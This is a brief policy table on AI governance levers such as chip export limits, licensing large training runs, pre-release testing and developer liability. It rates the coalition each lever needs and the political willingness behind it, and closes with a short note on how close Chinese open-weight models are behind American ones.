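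| Lever | Smallest coalition that could make it work | Willingness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting chips | The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan | Considerable against China, little for limits on American companies |
| Licensing large training runs | The United States for most frontier models; China too for a lasting limit | Bills in Congress, but no joint proposal with China |
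| Training models to refuse some military uses | Congress, or all the Pentagon's possible suppliers together | Low, since the Pentagon punished the company that tried |
| Testing before release | The United States; the EU for models sold there | High among companies and in the EU, and growing in Washington |
| Keeping dangerous weights closed | The United States and China, plus any other country with a strong open developer | Low, since both governments see advantages in open models |
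| Making developers liable | Congress, or a few large US states | Low, though the SAFE AI Act includes it |

The US government could start testing and licensing American models on its own. But Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind, so it could not hold American companies back for long without China's cooperation.
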